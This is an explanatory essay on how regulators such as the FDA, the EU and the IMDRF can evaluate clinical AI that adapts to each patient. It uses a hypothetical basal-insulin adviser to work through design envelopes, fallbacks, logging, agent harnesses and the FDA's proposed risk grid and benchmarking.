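# Regulating clinical AI that adapts to each patient: evidence from past records to pilots and market surveillance

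## What it means for a clinical AI to reconfigure for each patient

A patient-adaptive system is a clinical AI system whose settings, model or sequence of steps differ from one patient to the next. Examples include insulin pumps that learn how much insulin their wearer needs, experimental seizure predictors that train on one person's recordings, and software agents that choose which records and tools to consult for each case. A patient's configuration is the combination of settings, model version, data sources and tools in use for that patient at a given time. Regulators have to judge these systems under laws written for products that don't change after approval and are the same for every user.

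The iLet Bionic Pancreas, an automated insulin-dosing system for type 1 diabetes, is an authorised product of this kind. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), its algorithm starts from the user's body weight and needs no other dosing parameter. Every five minutes the software reads a glucose sensor and computes a dose, and one of its three controllers keeps adapting to the wearer's background need for insulin, according to the device summary in the Innolitics database of FDA clearances. Two people who both weigh 70 kg would therefore start with the same settings, but a month later the same glucose reading may well lead to different doses for each of them.

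The indications for use that the FDA cleared let the software increase, decrease, maintain or suspend every basal dose by itself, and RegDataLab's *510(k) K220916* dates the clearance to 19 May 2023. The agency cleared a procedure for finding settings, for a stated purpose and a stated group of patients. It did not see the settings that either pump would arrive at, because those did not exist yet. Each wearer's safety depends on the procedure working in that person as it worked in the people who tested it.

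### Four kinds of variation

A hypothetical basal-insulin adviser makes the possibilities easier to compare. This software recommends a daily dose of basal insulin, the long-acting insulin that covers the body's background need, to adults with type 2 diabetes. Its recommendation is y = f(x; θ), where x is the data it reads about the patient today, θ is its stored numbers (its parameters) and f is the program that combines them. The maker could build this software in four ways.

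| Kind of variation | How the adviser would work | What differs between patients |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, different inputs | One formula reads each patient's weight, kidney function and fasting glucose | x only |
| Tuned parameters | A personal dose factor moves between two limits as readings arrive | x, and one or a few numbers in θ |
| Personal retraining | The model retrains on one patient's own glucose history | x, and potentially all of θ |
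| Run-time selection | The software picks the records, calculators and sub-models it will use for each case | x, and the route through f |

Regulators classify such software as *locked* or *adaptive*. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may give different outputs before and after an update. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* adds that a locked model does not change because nothing can update its parameters or configuration.

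An adviser that runs one formula for every patient is clearly locked. In *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) give the real example of IDx-DR, which screens for a diabetic eye disease and which the FDA authorised in 2018.

Tuned parameters are harder to classify as locked or adaptive. Suppose the adviser multiplies body weight by a daily dose factor that starts at 0.2 units per kilogram and may move between 0.1 and 0.5. Two patients who each weigh 80 kg both start on 16 units a day. If one settles at a factor of 0.15 and the other at 0.45, they end on 12 and 36 units. The maker could still argue that the adviser is locked, because the rule that moves the factor never changes. If g is that rule and h is the patient's past readings, the factor is θ = g(h), and the recommendation f(x; g(h)) is a fixed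 function of today's reading x and the history h. The same reading and history therefore always give the same dose.

By this argument, a model that retrains itself every night would also count as locked, because a training algorithm is a fixed rule that turns past data into parameters (once someone has fixed its random starting point). The word "locked" would then no longer distinguish one kind of model from another. Under the glossary's wording, the tuned adviser is adaptive because its parameters change. Tuning differs from retraining in how much of the range a tester can cover beforehand. With a single factor between 0.1 and 0.5, the maker can run the adviser at the bottom, at the top and at many points in between. A retrained model may have thousands of parameters, and no one can list the combinations that a given patient's data might produce.

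Researchers are already working on systems that retrain on one person. In *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, the philosophers Hatherley and Sparrow (2022) mention wearables and implants that learn to recognise an individual's abnormal heart rhythms or low-glucose episodes, or to predict seizures in people with drug-resistant epilepsy. They also point to "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning overwrites old and performance suddenly drops, a hazard that hardly applies to a tuned dose factor.

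A clinical AI that selects its components at run time can meet one part of the FDA's definition of "locked", that the system does not change with use, and fail the other, that the same input always gives the same output. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that coordinates a cardiovascular risk assessment. It may start one sub-agent to extract the patient's history, another to gather laboratory results and a third to write a summary for a clinician or the patient. None of these sub-models needs to learn anything, so the system does not change with use. Its output for the same input can still vary, because generative models, which write new text or images, may produce variable outputs, as MedTech Dive notes, and because the records or reference works the agent consults may have changed since the last run. The number of possible selections also grows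 quickly with the number of tools. An agent with six optional tools has 2⁶ = 64 possible selections, before counting the order in which it calls them.

A locked system always gives the same output for the same input, but its output may still change sharply when the input changes slightly. It could recommend 14 units to one patient and 30 to another whose laboratory values are nearly the same. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, therefore want regulators to look at whether a system treats similar patients similarly and stays reliable on new data. They argue that the division into locked and adaptive systems misses the central risks: covariate shift (the mix of patients changes), concept drift (the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes) and instability of the model itself. The first two can make a locked system unreliable even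 though its parameters stay the same.

The people who use a clinical AI add further variation. Gerke and colleagues give the example of computer-aided detection for mammograms, which US public insurers encouraged with financial incentives in the early 2000s. Physicians who used it performed no better than before, and in some ways worse, because of how they interacted with it. Clinics also differ in staffing, training, workflow and the quality of the data people enter, so even a locked product is used in many different ways.

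### Change over time and difference between patients

Hatherley and Sparrow distinguish two meanings of "adaptive". In *diachronic* evolution, one system responds differently to identical data in January and in June. In *synchronic* variation, two copies in different hospitals or patients respond differently on the same day because each has learned from its own surroundings. In the notation above, θ for patient A in June differs from θ for A in January (diachronic) and from θ for patient B in June (synchronic). A tuned or retrained adviser shows both kinds of difference. Run-time selection also produces synchronic variation, but without learning.

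Most discussion has dealt with change over time, and Hatherley and Sparrow think it has underestimated the problem of copies diverging from one another. A regulator can follow a product that only changes over time as a single system, but if its copies diverge, the regulator should in principle follow each one, which would burden everyone involved. More copies also make it more likely that at least one will go badly wrong. For example, if each patient's copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of learning something dangerous, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 10,000 copies does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. Because each copy has only one patient, a dangerous one produces very little data by which anyone could recognise it.

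Federated learning can prevent copies from diverging. Each device or hospital trains on its own data and shares only the resulting model changes, which a central server merges into one common model. That works for a product that should be the same everywhere, but in the insulin adviser it would remove the personal adaptation the patient wants. Hatherley and Sparrow accept that suppressing the variation may in some settings reduce the quality of care for particular patients. With implants, the shared model also requires devices that can send and receive updates, which exposes them to hacking and leaks of private data.

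Clinicians face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A doctor who has learned how far to trust the adviser with one patient cannot trust it to the same degree with the next, whose copy behaves differently. Hatherley and Sparrow concede that doctors who work in several hospitals already cope with equipment that each hospital sets up differently, but they worry that a learning system may change too fast for its users to keep up.

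Once a regulator has found a medical AI safe and effective, it must decide whether to authorise only the version it examined or also the versions the system will become as it learns. Babic and colleagues named this the "update problem", and they write that it typically does not come up for drugs and ordinary devices. Allowing the system to learn exposes patients to faults that arise after the review. Authorising only the examined version gives makers a reason to leave a mediocre product alone because, as Gerke and colleagues point out, applying for an update costs money and signals that the current version has a deficiency.

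It is not easy to tell whether an update is an improvement. The FDA's 2019 paper describes a hypothetical hospital monitor that, after retraining, warns of a patient's collapse 15 minutes before the onset, with the same sensitivity and rate of false alarms as the old version. Gerke and colleagues reply that nurses and doctors who hear an alarm so long before anything visible happens may start to doubt it and respond to it less. They suggest that if a system ran without any human involvement, a regulator could approve an update after retesting it on a reference set of patients.

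That remedy does not work well for a model that has adapted to one person. The model may do worse on a reference set of other people because it now suits that person. Babic and colleagues described the update problem for one product with successive versions, but here it arises separately for each patient, on a different date. Babic and colleagues would address it mainly with continuous monitoring and less with plans for future changes written in advance. The FDA has since emphasized such plans, which can cover changes specific to one site or patient, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains.

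### Context switching and contextual errors

The case for letting a system vary between patients rests on the harm that uniformity does. *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* (Li and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) calls that harm *contextual error*, meaning an output that looks plausible but misses critical information about the patient or the situation. In one of its examples, a patient comes to the emergency department with severe symptoms and an oncology referral they never followed up. Reminding the patient to book the appointment is medically correct but useless if they live far from the clinic, have no childcare or cannot take time off work. The basal-insulin adviser could make a more dangerous contextual error. It could raise the dose in response to high glucose without the information that the patient is on a short course of steroids, which push glucose up.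 When the steroids stop, the higher dose may drive the patient's glucose dangerously low.

Li and colleagues propose reducing contextual errors through *context switching*, in which the system adjusts its reasoning while it runs, without retraining, to the specialty, the population, the available data and the person it is addressing. A model that classifies tumours from microscope slides would turn to laboratory values and clinical notes when the slides are missing. An executive agent would decide which specialised agents a case requires. Li and colleagues present this as a vision for the field and report no trial in which context switching reduced contextual errors. They also warn that poorly coordinated switching can make a system brittle where one component hands over to another.

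Another of their examples shows that variation can itself be an error. An international study computes a score of organ function from patients' data. The score is misleading if it ignores how common a disease is in each region, but also if it differs between two patients with the same clinical profile because of their sex or race, with no clinical reason. So when an evaluator finds that a system treats two patients differently, they need to know which facts about the patients drove the difference before they can judge whether it was justified. They can only find out if the system keeps a record of what it consulted. Evaluators cannot test every mix of specialty, population and workflow. Li and colleagues consider training on every such mix infeasible, and rely on evaluation to expose how a system fails.

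### What device and drug law take as fixed

In US law, whether software is a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose. The statutory definition, quoted by Gerke and colleagues, covers any article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease", or in its cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. It excludes articles that achieve their main purpose through chemical action in the body or by being metabolised, as drugs do. It also excludes software for hospital administration, patient records or a healthy lifestyle, and some limited decision support. Software that tells patients how much insulin to inject would almost certainly count as a medical device.

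The authorisation covers an *intended use*, which is the medical purpose, patients and users for which the maker may sell the device. A device can reach the US market by one of three routes, depending largely on its risk.

- In a 510(k) notification the maker argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.
- De Novo classification is for a new type of device, of low to moderate risk, that has no such predecessor.
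- Premarket approval (PMA), for the devices of highest risk, requires the maker to prove safety and effectiveness with evidence about the device itself.

On all three routes the maker submits a version, the FDA judges it, and the maker sells that version until it applies to change it. In its 2019 paper, the FDA acknowledges that this system was not designed for adaptive AI. The paper sorts modifications into changes of performance, inputs and intended use, and the agency expects that retraining on new data would generally require review before marketing. Read literally, this would require the maker of an adviser that retrains in every patient to keep filing applications indefinitely. Run-time selection is also a problem, because an agent that picks its data sources case by case may change its inputs several times in a morning. The paper's example of a changed input is software for detecting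 atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, that begins to read blood-oxygen data alongside heart rate.

Patient-adaptive products break the assumption of one unchanging version, but the FDA has still cleared at least one through the 510(k) route. In November 2022, Hatherley and Sparrow wrote that regulators had approved only locked machine-learning systems. Six months later the FDA cleared the iLet software as substantially equivalent to an older device, in the middle of its three risk classes, even though the summary on Innolitics describes algorithms that "continually adapt" to each individual over a lifetime. The summary's term, "adaptive control algorithms", comes from control engineering, where self-adjusting controllers have a long history. The FDA could make the comparison because the procedure for adapting was fixed and could be described. The adviser with a tuned dose factor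 could probably be cleared the same way. With personal retraining, it is much less clear what to compare, and clearance has to depend more on a written limit on what may vary.

A clinical AI that adapts to each patient may no longer have a fixed version, but it can keep the same intended use. The adviser still recommends basal insulin to adults with type 2 diabetes, however much its dose factor changes. Intended use is harder to pin down for systems built on generative models, which may accept open-ended questions and perform several tasks, including some outside the purpose that the regulator examined. In a discussion paper of August 2026, quoted by RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, the FDA acknowledges that the usual testing methods, meant for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs", may not suit such devices because the range of inputs and outputs may be too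 large for a representative sample.

The manufacturer also remains responsible for the whole device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, even if another company supplies the general-purpose model inside it. The FDA acknowledges that agents that plan and use tools pose special risks, but it proposes no separate regime for them. The FDA's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither guidance nor policy.

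In the European Union, a maker must complete a conformity assessment before putting the CE mark on a device and selling it. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the maker compiles technical documentation showing that the device meets the general safety and performance requirements, and an independent organisation, called a notified body, checks the case for all but the lowest-risk devices. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverging Regulatory DNA in Adaptive Medical AI*, count this regime, like the American one, among those originally designed for fixed-function devices. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI systems. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* (2026) identifies the Act's premise as traceability, meaning that institutions must be able to reconstruct and audit what a system did at every stage. When a system adapts to each patient, one technical file no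 longer describes the device in front of the patient. The traceability requirement still applies and becomes more demanding, because the maker would have to be able to say which configuration was used for each patient on a given day.

Drug approval assumes that even more is fixed. The maker defines a substance and a dose or dosing schedule, gives it to one group of patients and compares their average outcome with that of another group. Insulin has never fit this model well, since doctors adjust its dose to each patient. But under the law that adjustment is up to the prescriber, and the FDA, as Gerke and colleagues note, does not regulate the practice of medicine. Once software adjusts the dose, a decision the doctor used to make becomes part of a product, and the regulator has to judge it.

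Averages are a weaker guide when the AI reconfigures for each patient. Suppose that out of 100 patients on the adviser, 95 gain one point on a health scale and five lose ten. The average is a gain of 0.45 points, and the trial succeeds. The same pattern can occur with a drug, but there every participant at least took the same substance on the same schedule, and the next patient will too. Researchers can still randomise patients between the adviser and usual care to get a fair estimate of the adviser's average effect as a method of assigning doses. A doctor can learn much less from that estimate about any single configuration, which perhaps only one participant had.

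## Writing down what may vary and what may not

No maker can test every configuration that a patient-adaptive system might reach, so the first task is to write down how much the system may adapt. The maker lists every part of the configuration that may vary and the values each part may take. It also sets limits that hold for every patient, whatever the system learns. The list and the limits form the *envelope*. The maker then specifies a *fallback*, either a safe behaviour or a handover to a human, for when the system reaches a limit, and decides what the system must record about each configuration.

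### Limits for the insulin adviser

Suppose the maker of the basal-insulin adviser chooses the rules below. Every patient now starts on the same dose, instead of one based on weight.

| Part of the specification | Rule |
|---|---|
| What may vary | The daily dose, and the personal model that proposes changes to it |
| Starting dose | 10 units a day |
| Largest increase | 2 units every three days |
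| Highest dose | 0.5 units per kilogram of body weight |
| Fallback | After any glucose reading below 70 mg/dL, stop recommending doses and hand over to a clinician |
| Record | Each recommendation, with the readings, weight, model version and limits behind it |

The numbers resemble schedules doctors commonly use to adjust basal insulin, but they are only an example. A real maker would have to justify each one from current diabetes guidelines.

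Every three days, the adviser can raise the dose by 2 units, keep it or lower it by 2. Over two months, its 20 decisions could produce about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) dose histories, or somewhat fewer once the limits rule some out. A computer could run a short calculation for each history, but each could also occur with countless patterns of glucose readings, meals and illness.

The limits are much easier to check than the histories, provided that fixed code enforces them separately from the personal model. If the patient's current dose is d, the model proposes p and the patient weighs w kilograms, the code passes on

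min(p, d + 2, 0.5w)

and replaces d + 2 with d if fewer than three days have passed since the last increase. Even if the model goes badly wrong and proposes 500 units, a patient on 20 units gets a recommendation of no more than 22.

For someone who weighs 80 kg, the cap is 40 units. A tester then has only 21 doses to consider (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 40), and can try the three moves from each, along with some absurd proposals. If the dose starts within the limits and the code blocks every move that would take it outside them, it stays within them however many moves are made. This holds for every patient, no matter what their personal model has learned.

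The cap is correct only if the recorded weight, w, is correct. If a clinic records weight in pounds, an 80 kg patient appears as 176, and the cap rises from 40 units to 88. Some people do weigh 176 kg, so a simple plausibility check might not catch the mistake. Weight also changes. If the patient goes from 80 kg to 72, the cap falls to 36 units, and the code has to apply the new cap even when the model proposes no change. The envelope must therefore cover the inputs as well as the doses.

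### Patient-matched implants

Device makers already sell products that differ for every patient, such as jaw implants 3D-printed from a CT scan. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, calls such products *patient-matched*. According to the IMDRF's *Definitions for Personalized Medical Devices* (2018), the maker fits the device to the patient's anatomy within a *specified design envelope*, made up of minimum and maximum dimensions, limits on mechanical performance and other factors that characterise the device for production. For a helmet that corrects the shape of an infant's skull, for example, a prosthetist sends images of the head, and the maker produces the helmet within parameters it has already validated.

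Regulators do not review each helmet. IMDRF's *Personalized Medical Devices* (2023), a guide to regulatory pathways, treats patient-matched devices as mass-produced ones that vary within a specified range, and they go through the usual approval for their risk class. The maker decides in advance what may vary, even if a doctor supplies the scans. A technical companion from the same year, also titled *Personalized Medical Devices*, explains how to set up and test the envelope. Combined, the two documents describe roughly this procedure:

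1. The maker defines the range of patient needs and intended uses that the envelope has to cover.
2. It lists every parameter that can vary, including materials and the clinical setting. For each numerical parameter it states the lowest and highest value, the smallest increment and the unit. For the others it lists every permitted category.
3. It uses a risk analysis to find the worst-case designs within those bounds. There may be more than one.
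4. It tests those designs, physically or by simulation, against acceptance criteria in a validation plan.
5. It keeps the information that matched each device to its patient for at least 15 years for implants and five years for other devices, or for the projected life of the device if that is longer.

Most of this carries over to the adviser. Its dose runs from 0 to 0.5 units per kilogram in steps of 2 units. A maker who states the unit of every parameter is less likely to confuse pounds with kilograms. The technical companion also recommends an expiry date for the images used to design a device, because patients change. For a plate that repairs the skull or face, it suggests six months for adults and three for patients whose bones are still growing. The adviser could apply similar expiry dates to body weight and kidney function, and not raise the dose when those data are out of date.

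A doctor sometimes needs a device outside the envelope. The 2018 definitions describe a surgeon who asks for a hip-socket implant to bridge an area of lost bone. The implant exceeds the dimensions the maker has validated, and its screw holes go beyond the number and positions the maker has modelled or tested. The implant then counts as *custom-made*, and the surgeon, who specifies the design, takes on some of the responsibility. The forum reserves this route for people whom no device on the market can serve adequately. The adviser's equivalent would be to hand over to a clinician who sets the dose personally.

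The IMDRF's *adaptable* devices offer a model for software that selects its components at run time. These are mass-produced devices that someone adjusts or assembles for the patient, such as a spinal implant that a surgeon builds from hooks, screws and rods. The IMDRF wants the maker to analyse the combinations it allows and to validate the instructions for assembly. The maker of a tool-using agent could likewise permit only the combinations of tools that the maker has analysed.

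But all this is an analogy, because the technical companion excludes devices whose personalisation lies in software or in a drug. The analogy also needs caution because engineers can often work out from shape and load which design will fail first, but there is no such ordering for learned models. A bone plate in the lower jaw, for instance, has to withstand greater forces than one in the upper jaw. A model may propose sensible doses at both ends of its range and a bad one for some combination of age, weight and kidney function in between. Testing the extremes works for the fixed code that enforces the limits, but it is a poor test of how well the model chooses among the permitted doses.

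### What the FDA requires of insulin controllers

The FDA has written rules for *interoperable automated glycemic controllers*, software that calculates insulin doses and sends them to a pump. When it classified the first one, Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ, in December 2019, it put this type of device in the middle risk class, subject to *special controls*, requirements specific to one type of device. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added these controls to the federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356.

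The special controls set no maximum dose and do not mention learning. Makers choose their own limits and must show that the product works within them. They need clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic situations, and a study showing that users can operate the device safely. If the controller works with several types of insulin, they must provide data for each type or explain why this is unnecessary. The label must warn against use in children unless data or other information show that it is safe for them. The FDA's order also lists measures against each of 12 identified risks, and makers must trace every hazard to a control they have validated in the final design.

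The regulation restricts the inputs too. The controller may take glucose readings only from monitors that the FDA has cleared for this purpose, unless the agency accepts an alternative, and it must keep operating safely when data arrive outside the specified bounds. The maker must also show that therapy stays safe when the connection to a monitor or pump fails, and when it comes back. For example, if the controller of the Omnipod 5 insulin pump receives no glucose data for 20 minutes, it switches to a limited mode that delivers no more than a preprogrammed amount of basal insulin, according to Innolitics. Full automation resumes once a valid reading arrives.

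The adviser's fallback is incomplete by comparison. After "stop and hand over", patients still don't know what to inject that night. Repeating yesterday's dose may cause another low, and skipping it leaves them without basal insulin. The pump can change its delivery within minutes, but nobody can take back long-acting insulin once it is injected. So the maker would have to specify either an interim dose or an instruction to call the clinic before injecting, including what happens if nobody answers. The adviser also needs a separate rule for missing data, for example that the dose never rises without a reading from the past three days.

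Controllers must also record critical events, including at least the commands the software issued, the confirmations it received, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. An investigator can use this record to establish, for example, that a pump delivered 3 units at 2 a.m. The regulation's minimum list does not include the learned settings that led to the command, so the maker of a patient-adaptive system would need to add them. Without them, an investigator could not rerun the decision or tell whether the model had learned something dangerous or received a wrong reading.

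The adviser only recommends doses and does not control a pump, so a neighbouring rule probably fits it better. Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358* describes devices that recommend changes to insulin therapy using inputs that include continuous glucose monitor data. An adviser that used only finger-prick readings might not fit that description.

### Therapies made for one patient

Some cancer treatments are made by modifying the patient's own immune cells, so each batch is for one person. Regulators judge the manufacturing process, and the maker then tests each batch against fixed criteria, such as identity, potency and sterility, before the hospital infuses it. A retrained personal model could go through a similar release test. Before a new version took effect, the software would run it on a fixed set of cases and reject it if, for instance, it proposed more insulin when glucose was lower, with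 everything else the same. Such a test can catch a broken model, but it cannot show that the model suits the patient, because the cases come from other people.

Gene therapies for very rare diseases go further, because the molecule itself may differ between patients. In February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, for situations with too few patients for a randomised trial. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) reports that developers must identify a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality with a clear connection to the disease, and a therapy that targets it directly. The law firm McDermott points out in *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* that the framework is not a new approval pathway and that developers must still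 meet the existing legal standards. The guidance was still a draft in June 2026.

The FDA released a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), on 27 October and asked for comments by 27 November. It contains something very close to an envelope. According to *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, a summary by Michigan's biosciences industry association, MichBio, the developer defines an "Individualized Feature Space", the boundaries within which parts of the treatment may vary. One such part is the guide RNA, which directs the editing to the patient's mutation. The agency would treat a new variant inside the boundaries as a manufacturing change, and existing clinical evidence plus laboratory tests could support it without a new trial. The developer would need prior approval to widen the boundaries, and a fundamental change might require a new licence application.

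The drafts also specify which evidence carries over to the next variant. According to the law firm AGG's summary of a June draft on prior knowledge, developers may share toxicology data between products that use the same delivery platform and route into the body, but may share data on unintended edits only if the guide RNA, the editor and the cell type are all the same. The October draft likewise expects developers to assess unintended edits for each combination of guide RNA and editor. For the adviser, evidence about the fixed code and the connection to the glucose meter would carry over from one patient to the next, but evidence about a retrained model's accuracy would not.

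However, the adviser's maker could not use these drafts to argue for skipping a trial. Type 2 diabetes is common, so there are plenty of patients to randomise. These gene therapies also correct a known fault in a single gene, so scientists have reason to expect the next variant to work like the last. Nobody has a comparable account of why a model with thousands of learned parameters should work in the next patient. A laboratory can also examine a new guide RNA before anyone receives it, whereas the adviser may retrain every night.

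### Harm within the limits

The main weakness of an envelope is that a permitted dose can still harm a patient. For example, a frail 50 kg patient who needs only 12 units has a cap of 25. The adviser can raise the dose from 10 to 16 units in nine days without breaking a rule. A reading below 70 mg/dL should stop it, but by then the patient's glucose is already too low. If glucose drops at night and the patient measures only in the morning, there may be no such reading. The same 2-unit step is also a 20% increase for someone on 10 units but only 5% for someone on 40.

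More generally, a patient's glucose depends on the dose and many things that the software may not detect, such as meals, exercise and infections. The fixed code guarantees that the dose lies in the permitted range. It could guarantee a safe glucose level only if every dose in that range were safe in all circumstances, and hardly any useful dose is safe for someone who stops eating. The FDA gave a similar warning when it authorised the first automated controller. MobiHealthNews quotes the agency as writing that incorrect insulin calculations "can still occur" even though it had assessed the system's reliability, and that the associated risks include low and high blood glucose.

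One remedy is to set limits for each patient. A clinician could give the frail patient a cap of 0.3 units per kilogram, which is 15 units. A dose at that cap would still be 3 units too high, but the overdose could no longer reach 13 units. Clinicians should be able to tighten the maker's limits but not loosen them, since the maker's tests would not cover a wider range. Someone also has to identify which patients are frail. If the software did this, a mistake could make the patient's limit wrong too.

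The maker can also narrow the intended use, for example by excluding people who have severe kidney disease or are on a course of steroids. It can also restrict what the software may do. The FDA's *Product Classification* database lists a type of controller that can only suspend and resume insulin at specified glucose thresholds, which leaves far fewer ways to cause an overdose.

Each of these restrictions has a drawback. The people the maker excludes may be the ones who would gain most from a personal dose. A patient of 80 kg who needs 50 units will stay at 40, with high glucose, until a clinician steps in. If the maker keeps tightening the limits, the adviser eventually gives everyone nearly the same dose, and there is little point in letting it adapt. The envelope usefully limits how wrong a single recommendation can be, but the maker still needs evidence from patients that the doses within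 the envelope help them.

### Free text and tool-using agents

The adviser's limits are easy to state because its output is one number. A system that writes advice in ordinary language can lead a patient to exceed the cap without naming a dose, for instance by saying to "take a bit extra" after a large meal. A filter that looks for numbers would miss this. A second language model could check the meaning of each message, but it would also make mistakes, and nobody can list in advance all the sentences it would have to check.

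A better solution is to have a fixed dosing protocol calculate the dose. The language model collects the morning glucose reading and passes it to the protocol, and the software inserts the resulting dose into a prewritten sentence. The language model never chooses or phrases the dose, so the tester can check the limits as before.

Mistakes can still enter through the conversation. The model may record "one sixteen" when the patient said "one sixty", so the software should read the number back for confirmation. The patient may also mention that they have just started steroids or have been vomiting since last night. A protocol that accepts only numbers cannot take this into account when it calculates a dose. The maker can list such warning signs and have them trigger a handover, but the language model has to recognise them in whatever words the patient uses. This ability needs testing on real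 conversations, because limits on the dose cannot replace that testing.

An agent that chooses its own tools needs limits on its actions as well as its words. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer of software, the harness, between the agent and the patient's care. Each capability, or skill, has a card that states its intended use, accepted inputs, evidence, known failures and fallback. The agent may propose a next step, but the harness decides whether to permit it and whether a clinician must approve it first. If the agent supplies an unregistered input or tries a step that the maker has not foreseen, the process stops. A log records the versions of skills and rules, the outputs, the safety checks triggered and the clinician's actions. It covers much of what the insulin regulation's minimum list leaves out.

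Xu and colleagues also explain why checking each tool separately is not enough. Two validated tools can produce an unsafe result together if they use different units or assume different populations. For example, one tool might correctly report weight in pounds while the other correctly calculates a cap from kilograms. Xu and colleagues therefore want separate evidence for each combined pathway.

Their proposal is an architecture, not a working product. Its example is osteoporosis care, with nine skills that they do not claim to have validated or deployed, and they acknowledge that the harness cannot make an unvalidated model safe. The harness also gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive. Li and colleagues hope that a clinical AI will adapt its reasoning to each case, but under the harness it can follow only routes approved beforehand. That restriction seems well worth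 it for insulin doses. It is harder to justify for an agent meant to find overlooked facts in a patient's record, because nobody knows in advance where those facts will be. The maker could let such an agent search freely with read-only access, and require a clinician's approval before its findings change the treatment.

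## Deciding how much evidence the system needs

Once the envelope is written, the maker of the insulin adviser has to decide how much evidence to gather. That depends on how much harm a wrong dose could do and whether anyone would notice in time. The risk is higher when the adviser sends doses straight to a pump than when it shows them to a doctor, who can ignore one that looks wrong. Regulators generally ask for more evidence as the risk rises, though they measure risk in different ways.

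The FDA set out the most detailed current scheme in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and the FDA leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away, since the agency followed its 2019 paper on adaptive AI with an action plan in 2021 and published the key guidance only years later.

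The scheme is still useful for the adviser even if its dosing model generates no text. The FDA proposes to base the evidence a function needs on what the function does, whether or not it contains a language model, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a guide by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications.

### The FDA's risk grid

The FDA would place each software function on a grid with two axes. The horizontal axis shows how independently the function acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions along it:

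- **Informational, non-directive.** The function gives information without urging any action, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event.
- **Informational, action-directing.** It urges a particular action, such as seeking emergency care.
- **Action-taking, supervised.** It acts, for instance by prescribing a drug, while a health professional supervises.
- **Action-taking, fully autonomous.** It acts without that supervision.

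The vertical axis shows how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would therefore rank lower than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. Innolitics reports that the FDA also used basal insulin as an example. Advice on how to adjust it ranks high, and advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, although both are only information. Every version of the adviser therefore starts near the top of the grid.

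In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the regulatory specialist Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As software becomes more independent, people have fewer chances to catch its mistakes, so a mistake is more likely to hurt someone.

The positions on the horizontal axis have no sharp boundaries between them. The adviser is non-directive if it only shows a doctor the likely fasting glucose at doses of 12, 14 and 16 units, but it begins to steer the doctor if it prints the 14 in bold. In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less of an instruction. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a chatbot may also start with general information and become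 more directive as the conversation goes on. The FDA is therefore considering testing whole conversations.

The risk of an output may also depend on who receives it. Patients may be less able than clinicians to recognise a wrong answer, and generalists less able than specialists. The FDA is considering placing measurements and signal processing higher on the consequences axis too, because users often cannot check them.

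Software can do harm by calling for help too often as well as too rarely. If the adviser sent every patient with a reading below 100 mg/dL to hospital, it would miss few dangerous lows, but most of those patients would have normal glucose and no need to go.

### An exam for the device

Before approving a generative device, the FDA would assess it roughly as medicine assesses a new doctor, with an exam followed by supervised practice. The FDA reasons that it cannot test a device with open-ended inputs on every possible input, just as medical schools cannot test students on every case they might meet, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

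The exam is called *benchmarking*. The maker runs the device on many prepared cases, without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which the maker would choose those that fit the device's intended use and risk. For an insulin adviser that talks to patients and consults their records, the tests might look like this:

| Element | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | A patient who reports sweating and confusion gets urgent help |
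| Staying within scope | The adviser declines to adjust blood-pressure pills but still answers ordinary insulin questions |
| Calibration and deferral | It admits uncertainty when readings conflict, and hands over |
| Clinical knowledge | It accounts for kidney disease, which can make insulin last longer |
| Gathering information | It asks about steroids and missed meals before raising a dose |
| Calculation and measurement | It converts pounds to kilograms and queries a weight of 800 kg |
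| Communication | Patients with limited reading skills can repeat their dose correctly |
| Robustness | Rephrased questions and repeated runs lead to the same dose |
| Performance in subgroups | Its accuracy holds across ages, dialects and accents |
| Agentic conduct | It notices when a tool fails, and waits for approval before an irreversible step |

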